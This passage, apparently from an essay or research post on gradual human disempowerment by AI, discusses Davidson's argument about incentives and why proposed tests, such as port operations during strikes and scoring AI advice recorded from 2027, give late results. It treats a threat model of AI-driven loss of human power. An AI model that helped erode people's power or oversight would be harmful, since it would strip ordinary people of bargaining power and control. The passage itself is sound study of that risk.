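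Davidson's argument about incentives applies most strongly to the version of gradual disempowerment he finds least likely, in which even presidents and company owners lose power. If they keep power while most people lose it, the people best able to respond may have little reason to do so.

Some of the tests also produce results late. By the time a major port can keep operating during a strike, its workers have already lost most of their bargaining power, and it may be too late for them to demand anything in return. The trial of unwelcome advice and the comparison of companies could produce results by the early 2030s, but only if researchers start soon. To score AI's five-year advice in 2032, they have to begin recording it in 2027.
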